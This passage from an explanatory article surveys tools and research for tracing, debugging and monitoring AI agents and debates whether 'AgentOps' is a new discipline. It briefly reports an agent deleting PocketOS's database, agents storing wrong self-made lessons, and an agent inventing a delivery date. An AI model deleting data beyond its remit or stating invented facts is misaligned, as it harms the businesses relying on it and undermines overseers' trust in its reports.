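| Record model and tool calls | Langfuse, Arize Phoenix, OpenLLMetry |
| Search or restructure stored traces | AgentsView, VCC |
| Edit a recorded run and replay it | AGDebugger |
| Find the faulty step and classify the cause | AgentRx, AgentDebug |
| Score runs and tool calls | AgentEvals, TruLens |
| Explore patterns across many runs | Hodoscope |

Several products cover more than one function. MLflow, for instance, handles tracing, evaluation and monitoring. Wang and colleagues find that recording tools are the most mature, while diagnostic tools tend to serve one narrow purpose. Few methods test a suspected cause by changing it and running the agent again, partly because some actions can't be undone and some outside services can't be reset.

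Some developers are adapting the conventional debugger to agents. *AgentStepper* (2026) presents a tool that lets a developer inspect, control and change a coding agent's run, which it displays as a conversation between the model, the harness and the tools. Connecting the tool to each of three existing agents required changing only 39 to 42 lines of code. In a study with twelve participants, it helped them understand what the agents had done.

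### AI agents that read traces and propose repairs

People can't read every trace, so teams increasingly give the work to other agents. In Anthropic's research system, one agent tried out a badly described tool dozens of times and then rewrote the description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. The result is promising, but Anthropic doesn't report how many tools it tested or whether the answers improved.

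When diagnosing a failure from its trace, even the best large models miss the faulty step in most long runs, so engineers need to test an agent's diagnosis. Automatic repair makes it easy to try many changes, which increases the risk of accepting one that passed its tests by luck.

Lack of access can also limit these agents. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an agent that investigated eight database incidents at a large technology company, making about 3,000 tool calls in 27 sessions. Its author concludes that lack of access limited the agent more than its reasoning did. The author worked at the company and directed the agent, and could not compare it with an agent that had more access. The conclusion is still plausible, because an agent cannot recover a tool result by reasoning if the result was never stored.

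One team in Pan and colleagues' study gives its incident agents read-only access. The agents write bug reports, and engineers make the changes. An agent with wider access could do the kind of damage PocketOS suffered when an agent deleted its database.

Some systems also let agents store lessons from earlier runs. Huo and colleagues warn that these lessons can be wrong or contradict one another, and ask who will audit an agent that changes its own behaviour. In the shop, an agent that stored the lesson "split orders arrive on Friday" could repeat one made-up date hundreds of times. The shop should test a new lesson as it would test a change to the prompt.

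### A new discipline or ordinary observability

Researchers and practitioners disagree about whether this work is a new field. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is, and calls it AgentOps. The paper divides AgentOps into the same four stages as conventional operations: monitoring, detecting anomalies, finding the cause and resolving the problem. But it argues that conventional methods can't detect failures such as a plan based on an invented fact. Pan and colleagues also describe "agent engineering" as an emerging discipline.

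*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) adds that engineers haven't settled what to observe. A single model call reveals too little, a full run takes a lot of work to examine, and measuring how an agent usually behaves requires many runs of the same task, which live traffic doesn't provide.

Others see agent observability as a familiar problem with more data. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes LangSmith, a widely used commercial tracing platform, as essentially conventional performance monitoring adapted to model calls. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) reports on agents that produce the same kind of telemetry as the systems they monitor, so the same tools can analyse both. Each agent writes a separate log, and engineers must join the logs to follow one request. The paper proposes using a shared trace identifier,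 as Dapper does.

Charity Majors, a co-founder of the observability company Honeycomb, argued for richer data before agents became the main reason for it. In Tractable's *Honeycomb CTO Charity Majors*, she criticises companies that keep logs, metrics and traces in separate tools, which leaves engineers to match them by eye. She would store one detailed event for each operation, with as many fields as developers find useful, and derive the metrics and traces from those events. In bitdrift's *Charity Majors*, she says that agents that write, release and debug code make such unified data more necessary. Honeycomb, which sells a product built on this idea, likewise presents unpredictable AI failures as a reason to adopt observability in *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026).

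The refund to Anders supports Majors's view. The shop can check that refunds go to the sender's account without a judge model or new theory, as long as a developer thought to record both accounts in the same event.

The made-up delivery date fits that view less well. A program can look for dates that no tool returned, but it can't check for every other unsupported promise an agent might make. The shop needs people to decide what counts as a failure, a judge model to look for failures, and repeated runs to test whether a repair worked. Statisticians and quality inspectors have long used similar methods, so AgentOps is partly a new combination of old skills. But few engineers who run conventional services have needed these methods to decide whether a reply with status 200 was a failure.
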